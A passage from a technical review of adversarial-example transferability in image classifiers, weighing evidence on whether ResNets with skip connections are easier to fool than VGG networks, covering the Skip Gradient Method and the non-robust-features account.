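Dividing the gradient by the sum of its absolute values gives every step the same weight. The factor μ, which Peng and colleagues set to 1, controls how much of the earlier sum remains. The attack then uses gₖ₊₁ in place of the gradient. Averaging over steps smooths out directions that matter only at one point on the source network, and the resulting examples usually transfer better.

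The benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes ten attacks designed for vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and use attention, a mechanism that combines information across patches. Nine attacks used the same standard transformer, ViT, as the source, and the tenth used one that its inventors had trained. The budget was again 16/255.

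The next table summarises the results against ResNet-50 and the VGG network in each study. The averages are over attacks, and a positive gap means the VGG network was the easier target.

| Study | Source | VGG target | Attacks | Average against ResNet-50 | Average against VGG | VGG minus ResNet-50, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Inception-v3 | VGG-19 | 7 | 64.8% | 71.2% | +2.5 to +13.3 points |
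| Peng and colleagues | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | 7 | 95.7% | 92.1% | −6.4 to −1.1 points |
| Wang, Ge and colleagues | Vision transformer | VGG-16 | 10 | 51.4% | 78.8% | +13.3 to +62.4 points |

When adversarial examples were made on Inception-v3, all seven attacks fooled VGG-19 more often than ResNet-50. MI-FGSM, for example, fooled VGG-19 59.5% of the time and ResNet-50 47.5% of the time. This is close to the neutral-source test proposed in the previous section, except that Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 both have BN and the original VGG-19 does not. If sharing BN helps examples transfer, it would have raised the success rate against ResNet-50 and narrowed the gap between the two targets.

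All seven attacks used the same source and the same two targets, so they are not independent confirmations of the gap. The gap was 12.0 points for MI-FGSM and 13.3 for AdaMSI, which both follow a single gradient at each step. It was only 2.5 to 4.8 points for the other five attacks, which sample several nearby images at each step. With 1,000 images, a gap of 2 or 3 points could be due to chance.

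The order reversed when DenseNet-121 was the source. Its examples fooled ResNet-50 more often than VGG-19 under all seven attacks, by 89.9% to 83.5% for MI-FGSM. Subtracting the rate against ResNet-50 from the rate against VGG-19 removes the strength of the source, and comparing the result across the two sources removes the weakness of the targets. For MI-FGSM, the result was 12.0 points with Inception-v3 and −6.4 points with DenseNet-121, a change of 18.4 points. In the additive model of the previous section, this change can come only from the bonus for related networks. If Inception-v3 is equally unrelated to both targets, DenseNet-121's bonus is 18.4 points larger against ResNet-50 than against VGG-19.

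Whether VGG-19 or DenseNet-121 was fooled more often also depended on the source model. Under all seven attacks, examples from Inception-v3 fooled VGG-19 more often (59.5% against 49.0% for MI-FGSM), while examples from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 more often (91.7% against 82.0%). ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 therefore seem to share vulnerabilities that VGG-19 has to a lesser degree, which makes DenseNets a biased source for comparing ResNets with VGG networks. In the older matrix, DenseNet examples fooled both families about equally. If the same bias was present there, examples from a neutral source would have fooled the VGG networks more often than the ResNets.

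ResNet-50's advantage is much larger in the vision transformer results. It was harder to fool than VGG-16 in all ten rows, by a median of 24 points. The largest gap came from an attack aimed at patches that draw the transformer's attention, which fooled VGG-16 87.0% of the time and ResNet-50 24.6%. Vision transformers, like ResNets, have skip connections around their layers. If sharing this design were enough to make examples transfer, ResNet-50 should have been easier to fool than VGG-16.

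Some attacks that used ResNet-50 as the source provide a stricter test, because the target most closely related to the source is the source itself, and this should have favoured success against ResNet-50. A single FGSM step fooled VGG-16 54.6% of the time and ResNet-50 49.2%. DeCoWA, which computes its gradients on elastically warped copies of the image, fooled VGG-16 98.7% of the time and ResNet-50 92.6%. Unless something else inflated VGG-16's rates, this VGG-16 was easier to fool than ResNet-50. Most other attacks made on ResNet-50 fooled it almost 100% of the time, which left no room for another target to score higher.

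### The choice of ResNet and its weights

All three rows of the summary table use ResNet-50, and a different ResNet might have changed the result. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but no VGG target, in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*. They used six attacks to make adversarial examples on Inception-v3 and the same number on a vision transformer. ResNet-18 was easier to fool in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 10.3 points with examples from Inception-v3 and 5.2 points with examples from the transformer. The largest difference was 15.3 points, larger than any gap between VGG-19 and ResNet-50 in Peng and colleagues' Inception-v3 results.

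The 2018 matrix has the same order. Examples from both VGG networks and both DenseNets fooled ResNet-18 more often than ResNet-101. Examples from DenseNet-121 fooled the two VGG networks 58.7% and 57.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for ResNet-18 and 50.7% for ResNet-101. With this source, a test of only one ResNet would have made ResNets look either weaker or stronger than VGG networks, depending on which ResNet it used. *TREND* avoided this problem on CIFAR by using four ResNets.

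A network's weights can matter as much as its number of layers. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend that researchers use the updated ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks. These weights come from training with stronger data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and are more robust than the old ones. If they followed their own advice, their benchmark compares a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe to a VGG-16 probably trained with the older one.

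This would help explain why ResNet-50 was so hard to fool. In all ten vision transformer rows, it was fooled less often than the other three convolutional networks, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and VGG-16. Training may therefore account for much of the difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The same doubt applies to the FGSM and DeCoWA results because they involve the same two targets. Those results are good evidence about these two networks but weaker evidence about the ResNet and VGG designs in general.

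Peng and colleagues describe their targets only as widely used pretrained models, so different training recipes could also have narrowed or widened the smaller gap they found between ResNets and VGGs. This was less of a problem in *TREND*'s CIFAR experiments, which trained both families with the same learning-rate schedule.

### Other differences between the experiments

The most obvious difference between *TREND* and the later tables is the dataset. These tables all use ImageNet, where *TREND*'s own pattern was weaker, so they conflict with *TREND* less than its general advice against ResNets would suggest. They don't show whether another study would find ResNets weaker on CIFAR.

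The ImageNet experiments also allowed larger changes to the images, with budgets of 15 or 16 on the 0–255 scale, compared with 8 in *TREND*. The targets may rank differently at these budgets. Checking this would require testing the same examples on the same targets at several budgets.

In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, VGG-16's errors on unmodified images could make it look more vulnerable to attack than it is. The researchers count any prediction that differs from the true label as a successful attack, and they do not mention removing images that the target misclassified before the attack.

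A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that ResNet-50 made no mistakes on the unaltered images, that VGG-16 misclassified a share e of them and stayed wrong under attack, and that both were equally easy to fool on the rest. One of the ten transformer attacks fooled ResNet-50 47.3% of the time and VGG-16 69.3% of the time. For clean errors to account for the whole difference, we need

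e + (1 − e) × 0.473 = 0.693

which gives e = 0.42. The other nine attacks require an even higher share. According to Su and colleagues, VGG-16 misclassifies 28.5% of ImageNet's validation images, so clean errors alone are unlikely to produce these gaps. The same calculation gives 11% for the FGSM examples made on ResNet-50, and clean errors could plausibly explain that whole result. For DeCoWA it gives 82%, so that result needs another explanation.

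This problem hardly affects the comparison by Peng and colleagues, whose networks classified almost all the clean images correctly, and it does not affect the 2018 matrix, because every network had labeled every image correctly.

Input size is less likely to explain the recent results. Wang, Ge and colleagues resized all their images from 299×299 to 224×224, so their targets did not need the crops and borders that Su and colleagues used. Peng and colleagues may have had to resize the examples from Inception-v3, which normally takes larger images than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. But those two networks normally take images of the same size, so resizing could favour one of them only if they depended differently on the fine detail that it removes.

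### Measuring transfer by distortion

All the rates above show how many images fooled a target within a fixed budget, but not how close the others came. They are also less informative near 100%. For example, with DenseNet-121 as the source, Peng and colleagues' own attack fooled ResNet-50 97.9% of the time and VGG-19 94.9% of the time. A smaller budget might have separated the two targets much more clearly, or reversed their order.

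*How to Choose your Best Allies for a Transferable Attack* therefore measures how far an image must move before the target's label changes. The attacker uses the source network to find a direction in which to change the image. The experimenters then move the image in that direction and record the smallest distance at which the target gives a wrong label. They divide the Euclidean length of the change by the square root of the number of pixel values so that images of different sizes can be compared. A real attacker would need a few queries to the target to find this distance.

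The paper compares the distance with two reference attacks on the same target. One is a white-box attack, which needs very little distortion. The other is a black-box attack that uses 2,000 queries and needs much more. With D for the average distortion over the test images, the score can be written as

T = (D_query − D_transfer) / (D_query − D_white-box)

A score of 1 means the transfer attack needs as little distortion as the white-box attack, and 0 means it needs as much as the query attack. A negative score means it needs more than the query attack.

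The two reference attacks can need very different amounts of distortion. Against one transformer-based network, the white-box attack reached a 50% success rate at a distortion of 0.19, while the query attack needed 9.7. An attacker who chose a source at random would do worse than the query attack almost half the time. Across the 48 networks in the study, one of the better transfer attacks averaged a score of −0.16 with a random source and 0.52 with the best source. An attack can therefore be inefficient even if it has a high success rate when large distortions are allowed.

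The score is designed to judge sources, and a defender should be careful with it. Because it measures each target against its own reference attacks, it removes some of the weakness that a defender wants to know about. Take two invented targets, both with a white-box distortion of 1:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Query attack | 9 | 5 |
| Transfer attack | 5 | 4 |
| Score T | 0.50 | 0.25 |

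Transfer attacks work better against target A by this score, but a smaller change fools target B, so B is weaker against this source. The average transfer distortion itself, measured along the same directions from several outside sources, would be more useful for comparing ResNets with VGG networks. It would not depend on a chosen budget or be capped at 100%.

The study found that ordinary ResNets were fairly easy targets by its score, but its 48 networks include no VGG for comparison. The most difficult target was also a ResNet, a ResNet-50 that its developers had made robust through adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), which left it with low accuracy.

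## Skip connections and the paths gradients take

Ravikumar and colleagues blame skip connections for ResNets' weakness to transfer attacks and cite *Skip Connections Matter* as also reporting it. If they are right, the weakness should appear on every dataset, because ResNets have skip connections on ImageNet as well as on CIFAR. But on ImageNet, examples made on an Inception network or a vision transformer fooled VGG networks more often than ResNet-50. Differences in training could have hidden an effect of the skip connections, so this result doesn't refute the explanation. A closer test has to start with how skip connections affect gradients.

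### How the gradient divides at each block

Take three residual blocks in a row. The first turns its input z₀ into z₁ = z₀ + f₁(z₀), and the next two do the same with modules f₂ and f₃. The derivative of each block is 1 plus the derivative of its module, and the chain rule multiplies the three together:

∂L/∂z₀ = ∂L/∂z₃ · (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

In a real network the derivatives are matrices and the 1 is the identity matrix, so the order of the factors matters. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms:

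1
+ f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′
+ f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′
+ f₃′f₂′f₁′

Each term is a path from the output back to z₀. At every block the path goes either through the module or around it. The term 1 goes around all three modules, f₂′ passes through only the second, and f₃′f₂′f₁′ passes through all of them.

Three layers of a plain stack compute f₃(f₂(f₁(z₀))), whose derivative is the single product f₃′f₂′f₁′, so the gradient has only one path back. In a ResNet, each block's skip connection doubles the number of paths. ResNet-18 has 8 blocks and therefore 256 paths, while ResNet-152 has 50 blocks and about 10¹⁵ paths.

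The expansion is slightly idealised. The original ResNets apply a ReLU after each addition, and a few of their skip connections contain a 1×1 convolution, so the 1 is not always an exact identity. The paths also depend on one another, because the value of f₃′ varies with z₂, which depends on the first two modules.

### The Skip Gradient Method

In *Skip Connections Matter*, Dongxian Wu and colleagues investigated which of these paths help adversarial examples transfer. They began with a small test on the last three blocks of an ImageNet ResNet-18. They made examples from 5,000 validation images using iterated FGSM with a budget of 16 on the 0–255 scale, then tried them on a VGG-19. The attacks succeeded 52.52% of the time with the full gradient and 62.10% of the time when the gradient skipped the last two residual modules, that is, with f₃′ and f₂′ set to zero in the formula.

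The path through all three modules gave the worst results. Its gradient has the same form as that of a plain stack, but these modules learned their weights alongside skip connections. A plain network's layers would have learned different weights, so the result doesn't show that a plain network makes a worse source. Wang and colleagues, who extended the method, note that success also falls when the whole gradient goes through the skip connections, because too little information about the input is left.

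The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) therefore shrinks the modules' contribution without removing it. During the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, each time it goes through a residual module:

(1 + γf₃′)(1 + γf₂′)(1 + γf₁′)

A path through k modules now has weight γᵏ, so the longest paths are reduced the most. Suppose each of three modules had a derivative of 0.5. The path that skips all three would supply 30% of the gradient with γ = 1, 51% with γ = 0.5 and 75% with γ = 0.2. Scaling by γ changes the attacker's gradient calculation but not the network's predictions, so the attacker no longer computes the true gradient of the loss.

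Wu and colleagues then attacked an Inception-v3 with examples from several sources, using ten steps of PGD and γ = 0.5. The table gives the average success rates over five random runs.

| Source | Residual blocks | PGD | PGD with SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 8 | 23.23% | 28.92% |
| ResNet-34 | 16 | 24.38% | 43.43% |
| ResNet-50 | 16 | 22.80% | 36.71% |
| ResNet-101 | 33 | 22.98% | 38.38% |
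| ResNet-152 | 50 | 26.56% | 44.84% |

SGM improves transfer from every source, by far more than the variation between runs, which was below one point. Wu and colleagues also observe that sources with more skip connections transfer better within each family of ResNets. The ordinary PGD column gives this little support, since the rate moves only from about 23% to 27% between 8 and 50 skip connections, and not steadily. ResNet-34, with 16 blocks, almost matches ResNet-152 with SGM. Many skip connections seem to matter mostly to an attacker who deliberately exploits them.

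Against VGG-19, the trend under the ordinary attacks reversed, with success dropping considerably as the source went from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. Deep ResNets may simply be poor sources for attacks on VGG networks, which could explain why ResNet examples transferred poorly to them in *TREND*.

Other methods achieve much of the same improvement without treating skip connections differently. With ResNet-152 as the source and VGG-19 as the target, plain PGD succeeded 45.03% of the time and SGM 79.90%. Adding momentum to PGD raised its success rate to 65.42%, and randomly resizing and padding the image at each step raised it to 74.01%. The improvements are partly additive. With DenseNet-201 as the source, combining momentum and random resizing fooled VGG-19 87.16% of the time, and adding SGM raised this to 93.00%.

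### Why short paths might transfer better

Wu and colleagues believe that skip connections expose "low-level information", meaning simple patterns that many networks use, while the residual modules add more specialised features. This explanation fits the results, but they did not measure which features the perturbations changed.

Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical account. It starts from the idea that an attack should transfer well if it makes an image less typical of its class, since networks tend to fail on unusual inputs. They measure how well the attack follows that direction:

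A = average of (∇L / ‖∇L‖₂) · (−∇ log p(x|y))

Here p(x|y) is the probability of an image x among natural images of class y, and all gradients are with respect to x. The minus sign is missing from the first line of their printed formula, but their description requires it. A higher A means the attack moves the image more directly away from its class.

They then prove that some γ between 0 and 1 makes A at least as high as it is for the ordinary gradient. The proof covers a model with one residual block, two input values and two classes, under a hinge loss and conditions on the block's first and second derivatives. It doesn't identify which γ to choose, and the resulting A may only equal that of the ordinary gradient. They call it an explanation for a specific setting. The proof doesn't include a target network, so it can't show whether skip connections make a target weaker.

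Wang and colleagues' experiments on other designs are more informative. An Inception-v3 block has no skip connection, but its branches vary in length from one to three convolutions. They multiplied the gradient by γ at each convolution, giving the branches weights of γ, γ² and γ³. With PGD and γ = 0.6, success rose from 29.74% to 45.43% against VGG-16 and from 13.76% to 20.77% against ResNet-152. They also obtained gains with a network designed by automated search. Skip connections are evidently one way to provide short paths, and the method works with others.

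A VGG network has no shorter path for an attacker to favour. Multiplying the gradient by γ at each layer would scale every term equally, and PGD would discard the change because it keeps only the gradient's sign. In *Backpropagation Path Search On Adversarial Transferability*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2023) got around this by splitting a convolution's filter k into a fixed filter s and the remainder k − s. The two parts together give the same output as k, but the attacker can now treat s as a skip connection and shrink the gradient through the remainder.

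Xu and colleagues combined this with similar changes to ReLUs and residual blocks, and searched for the best weights by testing candidates against VGG-19. Their examples from ResNet-152 fooled Inception-v3 83.82% of the time, compared with 53.16% for SGM. They don't report results with a VGG source, but nothing in the construction is specific to ResNets. An attacker can thus give any convolutional network artificial skip connections without changing its predictions, and therefore without changing how easy it is to fool as a target.

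*Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (2018) describes an earlier attack that multiplies each skip connection by a random factor after training, so that one source network yields many slightly different ones. Both this attack and SGM aim to improve transfer, though SGM weakens the modules rather than disturbing the skip connections. Xu and colleagues suggest that such attacks all keep the adversarial example from fitting the source network too closely, which may be a more general reason for the gains in transfer.

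### From the source to the target

All of these experiments change how an attacker makes examples on a source model. None of them compares a target with skip connections to an otherwise identical target without them, and *Skip Connections Matter* doesn't claim that ResNets are easier to fool than VGG networks. *TREND* therefore cites evidence that skip connections help the attacker on the source, which doesn't show that they weaken the target.

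The difference between the two roles is easiest to see for a small change δ. To a first approximation, the target's loss rises by

∇L_target · δ

The attacker computes δ on the source, and SGM changes δ by reweighting the source's paths. The other factor is the target's true gradient, in which every path has its normal weight because the target only classifies the image and doesn't run the attacker's modified backward pass.

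A target-side explanation would have to concern the forward pass. Suppose that a perturbation has changed a block's input by d. The block's output then changes by approximately

d + f′d

The skip connection carries the perturbation d forward unchanged, so it persists unless the module cancels it. In a plain layer, the output changes only by f′d, which could be much smaller. If f′ were 0.5 in three successive blocks, the perturbation would grow to about 3.4 times its original size in the residual network and shrink to an eighth in the plain one.

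This comparison is unfair because it gives both networks the same modules. A plain layer also has to carry the image's signal, so training would be unlikely to leave it with weights that shrink everything to an eighth of its size. If the layer learned to compute z + f(z), the perturbation would grow just as much as in the residual block. A skip connection also preserves the original image along with the perturbation. The attack's success depends on how large the perturbation becomes relative to the evidence for the correct label, and on whether the later layers turn it into evidence for a wrong one.

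To support the explanation, someone would need to run the same adversarial examples, made on another model, through matched networks with and without skip connections. They would need to show that the perturbation is better preserved in the networks with skip connections, that this causes more wrong labels, and that no other difference between the networks, such as accuracy, could explain the result. None of the experiments above does this.

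In a more promising version of the argument, short paths may carry a component of the gradient that all networks share, and this component may be especially large in networks with skip connections. If so, examples made with SGM, which emphasises short paths, should gain more against targets with skip connections than against targets without them. We can test this prediction with the success rates that Wu and colleagues report for PGD with and without SGM, shown in the next table.

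| Target | Skip connections | ResNet-152 source: PGD → SGM | DenseNet-201 source: PGD → SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 with BN | no | 45.03 → 79.90 | 57.61 → 82.66 |
| Inception-v3 | no | 26.56 → 57.22 | 36.01 → 65.48 |
| Inception-v4 | no | 21.03 → 48.57 | 31.76 → 58.77 |
| ResNet-152 | yes | – | 59.84 → 86.65 |
| DenseNet-201 | yes | 51.49 → 81.56 | – |
| SENet-154 | yes | 29.35 → 61.83 | 39.78 → 72.03 |
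| Inception-ResNet-v2 | yes | 19.10 → 45.44 | 25.92 → 54.97 |

With ResNet-152 as the source, the average gain was 31.0 points against targets without skip connections and 29.6 against targets with them. The largest single gain was against VGG-19. With DenseNet-201 as the source, the order reversed, and the average gains were 27.2 and 29.4 points, respectively. The prediction fails, or the effect is too small to stand out among seven very different targets.

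The table also includes Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet-v2. The same researchers designed both, creating the second by adding skip connections to Inception blocks. Inception-ResNet-v2 was harder to fool with both sources and both attacks. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in larger experiments that used a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and Inception-v3 as sources. Inception-v4 was easier to fool in 50 of the 51 rows of their three main tables, one of which seems to be an accidental copy of another. Most differences were only a few points, and the two designs differ in more than their skip connections, but the results are the opposite of what *TREND*'s explanation predicts.

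Wang and colleagues also did not find ResNets weaker than VGG networks when the attack was crafted on a model from outside both families. One of the strongest attacks crafted on Inception-v3, which targets internal features, fooled VGG-16 75.11% of the time and ResNet-152 51.34%. These rates include images the networks would have misclassified without an attack, but such mistakes could explain the whole gap only if VGG-16 misclassified about 49% of the unaltered images, far above its usual error rate.

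### Networks with and without skip connections

The direct test would be to train the same network with and without skip connections, then attack both versions with adversarial examples generated on an unrelated model. No published study appears to have done this. Several experiments have done parts of it, and they show why the full test is harder than just deleting a few connections.

*ResNet* (2025) trains ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without skip connections, and the version with them reaches a higher validation accuracy and a lower loss. Comparing these two as targets would therefore mix the effect of the skip connections with the effect of accuracy. Kaiming He's 18-layer pair would suit the comparison better because its two networks have nearly equal errors.

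A second difficulty is defining what it means to remove a skip connection. Yu and Tomasi (2019), in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability*, show that one can convert a simplified residual network into a plain network with the same number of parameters, and vice versa, without changing its output for any input. The two designs can therefore express the same functions, but training starts from a different point in each and reaches a different solution.

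This means that the trained target's wiring cannot by itself affect whether a transfer attack succeeds. Two networks that give the same output for every image will make the same mistakes on adversarial images, even if only one has skip connections. If skip connections do make ResNets weaker targets, they must do so by leading training to different weights. The equivalence is exact only for the simplified networks, but the conclusion about identical outputs holds for any two networks.

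RepVGG puts this into practice in a full-sized network. It trains with extra branches around each 3×3 convolution, including an identity connection where the sizes match. After training, it merges each convolution and its branches into a single convolution, leaving a plain VGG-style stack. *On the Vulnerability of Skip Connections to Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) confirms that the merged network has the same outputs and gradients as the original. It also found that removing the branches after training gave no protection against attacks that reconstruct training data from a model, and the same must be true of transfer attacks.

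RepVGG would make a good controlled test. An experimenter could train one copy with identity branches and one without, merge both into the same plain architecture, and attack them with the same examples. Any difference would come from the skip connections' effect on training. RepVGG also largely avoids the problem of unequal accuracy in comparisons with ordinary ResNets. On ImageNet, *RepVGG* (2021) reports a top-1 accuracy of 76.48% for its A2 version, 0.17 points above ResNet-50, and its A1 version is 0.29 points above ResNet-34. If ResNets were still easier to fool than these plain networks, a difference in accuracy could hardly be the reason.

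The closest thing to a published comparison uses white-box attacks. *Sparsity Meets Robustness* (2020) removes all the skip connections from a ResNet-20 and trains both versions on adversarial examples. It lists four accuracies for each, presumably one on unaltered images and three under attack:

| ResNet-20 | Unaltered | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With skip connections | 76.07 | 51.24 | 47.25 | 59.30 |
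| Without | 75.45 | 51.03 | 47.22 | 58.44 |

The version with skip connections was slightly better in every column, and the same was true of ensembles of two such networks. The paper calls skip connections "crucial" on this evidence, which seems too strong for differences of 0.03 to 1.35 points. More important here, there is no sign that they do harm. But adversarial training changes a network a great deal, so a small architectural effect in these networks doesn't rule out a larger one in ordinary ResNets.

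### Deep pursuit

In *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020) provide the most direct evidence that skip connections can make a network more robust. They compared residual networks with "chain" networks, made by removing the skip connections. The skip connections contained no weights, so both versions had the same number of parameters. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with FGSM.

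Their reasoning comes from sparse coding, which tries to rebuild a signal x from a few columns of a matrix B. It looks for the non-negative coefficients w that minimise

½‖x − Bw‖² + λ‖w‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most coefficients at zero. A ReLU layer can be read as a single, rough step towards the solution. Repeating the step gives a better solution, which theory suggests is also less sensitive to small changes in x.

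An existing method, layered basis pursuit, repeats its update step within one layer before moving on to the next, so any remaining error passes to later layers and builds up. Cazenavette and colleagues proposed deep pursuit, which treats the whole network as one sparse coding problem. It repeatedly updates all layers in turn, and each layer receives feedback from the layers after it. Skip connections let this feedback travel faster. In a small network, deep pursuit with skip connections overtook layered basis pursuit almost immediately, while deep pursuit without them needed more iterations to show a clear improvement.

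Ordinary ResNets pass an image through once, with no feedback, so the benefit of faster feedback doesn't apply to them. Cazenavette and colleagues also tested single-pass versions of their networks, which are more relevant here. The narrower residual networks, with 4 filters in each layer of the first block, were consistently more robust than the matching chain networks. Among networks twice as wide, two of the chain networks were more robust than their residual counterparts.

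They attribute the exceptions to these residual networks reaching zero training loss very early and so missing the later part of training, when robustness usually improves most. This is hard to reconcile with a training curve elsewhere in the paper, which shows the single-pass network becoming less robust as training continues. Another problem is that the deeper chain networks were difficult to train at all, so a residual network may have looked more robust at those depths simply because the chain network had learned less.

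Even the single-pass networks are unusual ResNets, because the researchers constrained the bias terms to fit the sparse coding theory. The attack was also white-box and took only a single step. A network can resist one step along its own gradient because that gradient poorly predicts the effect of larger changes, yet still misclassify an adversarial example made on another network. These experiments weaken the idea that skip connections are harmful in general, but they do not show how a standard ResNet responds to transferred examples.

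## Non-robust features that VGG networks may not learn

If skip connections make ResNets more susceptible to transfer attacks, they must do so by changing what the networks learn. According to one account of these attacks, ordinary training teaches networks to use non-robust features, and an adversarial example transfers when two networks have learned the same ones. VGG networks might then resist transferred examples because they learn fewer non-robust features.

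Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed this account in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They wanted to explain adversarial examples in general, not to compare architectures, but one of their figures includes a VGG network.

### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the image looks. Take a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and scale f so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

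average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to every image:

average of [minimum over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful for classifying natural images, but its average correlation with the correct label falls below zero under worst-case perturbations. An attacker can then make the feature indicate the wrong class.

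A linear feature f(x) = w · x makes the definition concrete. If the attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, the worst change lowers y · f(x) by ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

worst-case average = ρ − ε‖w‖₁

Whether a feature is robust depends on the budget ε. Suppose that ρ is 0.3 and the absolute values of the weights add up to 10. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case average is 0.2, so the feature is robust. With ε = 8/255, the budget in *TREND*, the worst-case average is about −0.01, so the same feature is non-robust.

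Ordinary training does not discourage networks from using non-robust features. In this model, a classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum of its features, and using any feature that correlates with the label lowers the loss. If two networks weight a non-robust feature similarly, a perturbation that reverses it will mislead both.

The definition of a non-robust feature covers more than the idea behind it. Suppose a robust feature is combined with a second term that is useless on natural images but that a tiny perturbation can make very large. The sum is useful and non-robust, although everything useful in it is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this objection and reply that their experiments rule out such cases. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) calls the definition vacuous because every dataset has non-robust features under it. The case for the theory therefore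 depends on the experiments.

### Training on images with the wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain information that helps a network classify ordinary images. On CIFAR-10 it has five steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, choose a wrong class t. In the version that matters most here, t is always the next class in the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
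3. Run 100 steps of PGD to make the ResNet-50 classify the image as t, while keeping the Euclidean length of the change within 0.5.
4. Store the altered image with the label t, and train a new network from scratch on these pairs.
5. Test the new network on unaltered images with their true labels.

The new network classified 43.7% of test images correctly, even though all its training labels look wrong to a person. A network that had learned from the visible animals would call a cat a deer, and would get almost every test image wrong. When Ilyas and colleagues chose t at random for each image, accuracy rose to 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training. They repeated the experiment on nine broad groups of ImageNet classes, with a larger budget, and got 64.4% accuracy with fixed targets and 87.9% with random ones.

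Fixed targets give stronger evidence than random targets, even though the score is lower. With random targets, the visible, robust features are unrelated to the labels before the perturbation, but the perturbation may strengthen them slightly in the direction of t. The network could then learn a little from them. With fixed targets, these features consistently point to the wrong class, so relying on them lowers the score.

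The two kinds of feature compete during this training. When Ilyas and colleagues tested the network against the shifted labels, where a cat counts as a deer, it scored 16.2%. It had learned more from the perturbations than from the animals. They also built a dataset by attacking an adversarially trained network, which mostly ignores fragile features. A network trained on those images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, so it had learned mainly from the animals.

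Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, investigated what non-robust features respond to. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 images with random targets, so that it should learn only non-robust features, and tested it on images rebuilt to contain only the features that a robust network uses. It scored between 21.4% and 23.4%, about twice the 10% expected by chance. They infer that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognisable patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. With fixed targets the scores were only 11.1% to 14.3%, although visible features count against the network in that version. If the inference is right, it is less obvious why VGG networks would not learn these features, since the patterns belong to the objects that every network has to recognise.

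### Transfer from ResNet-50 to other architectures

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with ResNet-50 and measured each one's accuracy on unaltered images. They also trained the same architectures in the ordinary way and measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled them. The architectures that learned more from ResNet-50's perturbations were also fooled more often by its adversarial examples, and VGG was lowest on both measures.

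They found the same pattern with targeted attacks, which fit the theory more closely. A network that has learned the features of class t that the perturbation adds should tend to predict t, while one that is fragile in some general way could predict any wrong label.

The figure suggests that VGG networks learn less from ResNet-50's perturbations because they pick up fewer of the features in them, which would also explain why attacks built on those features transfer less well to VGG. Ilyas and colleagues conclude only that the architectures that learn well from the relabelled images are likely to share features with ResNet-50. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, the same group, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), add that only certain architectures might be able to learn some of the features behind adversarial examples, but they do not claim to have found such a feature.

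Five architectures are a small sample for a correlation, and VGG's low accuracy is hard to interpret because the features compete. VGG may have been unable to learn the non-robust features, or it may have been able to learn them but relied more on the visible objects. Its accuracy on the shifted labels would help distinguish these explanations, since a network that learned the objects would score well there.

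Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using fixed targets. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 8/255, the new network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it had learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations. When the attack was instead limited to a Euclidean distance of 2.5, the network scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. The score therefore depends on the attack as well as on what an architecture can learn.

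### Fewer features or different ones

Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, points out that the figure covers only the non-robust features that ResNet-50 uses. An architecture's accuracy measures how well it captures those features. VGG's low position could mean that it uses few non-robust features of any kind, or that it uses different ones from ResNet-50.

An invented example shows why the figure cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose ResNet-50 uses eight equally strong non-robust features, numbered 1 to 8. One VGG network uses only features 1 to 4, and another uses features 1 to 4 and 9 to 12. Both VGG networks share four features with ResNet-50, so they should learn equally well from its perturbations and resist its adversarial examples equally well. But an attacker whose source model uses features 9 to 12 would fool only the second VGG network.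 Because that network also uses eight features, it is as exposed as ResNet-50, though to a different set of attackers.

In the additive model used earlier, the figure is one row of a transfer matrix, with ResNet-50 as the source. The difference between a ResNet target and a VGG target in that row is

(b_R − b_V) + c_R

where b is the weakness of each target and c_R is the bonus for transfer between ResNets. A VGG network with fewer non-robust features would have a smaller b_V. If it only had different features, b_V could equal b_R, and c_R would account for the whole difference.

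Measurements by Peng and colleagues suggest that VGG networks learn different non-robust features from ResNets, rather than fewer. If VGG-19 had learned fewer, it should have been harder to fool than ResNet-50 with examples from both outside sources. It was harder to fool with examples from DenseNet-121, but ResNet-50 was harder to fool with examples from the other source.

### Style transfer and the early layers of VGG

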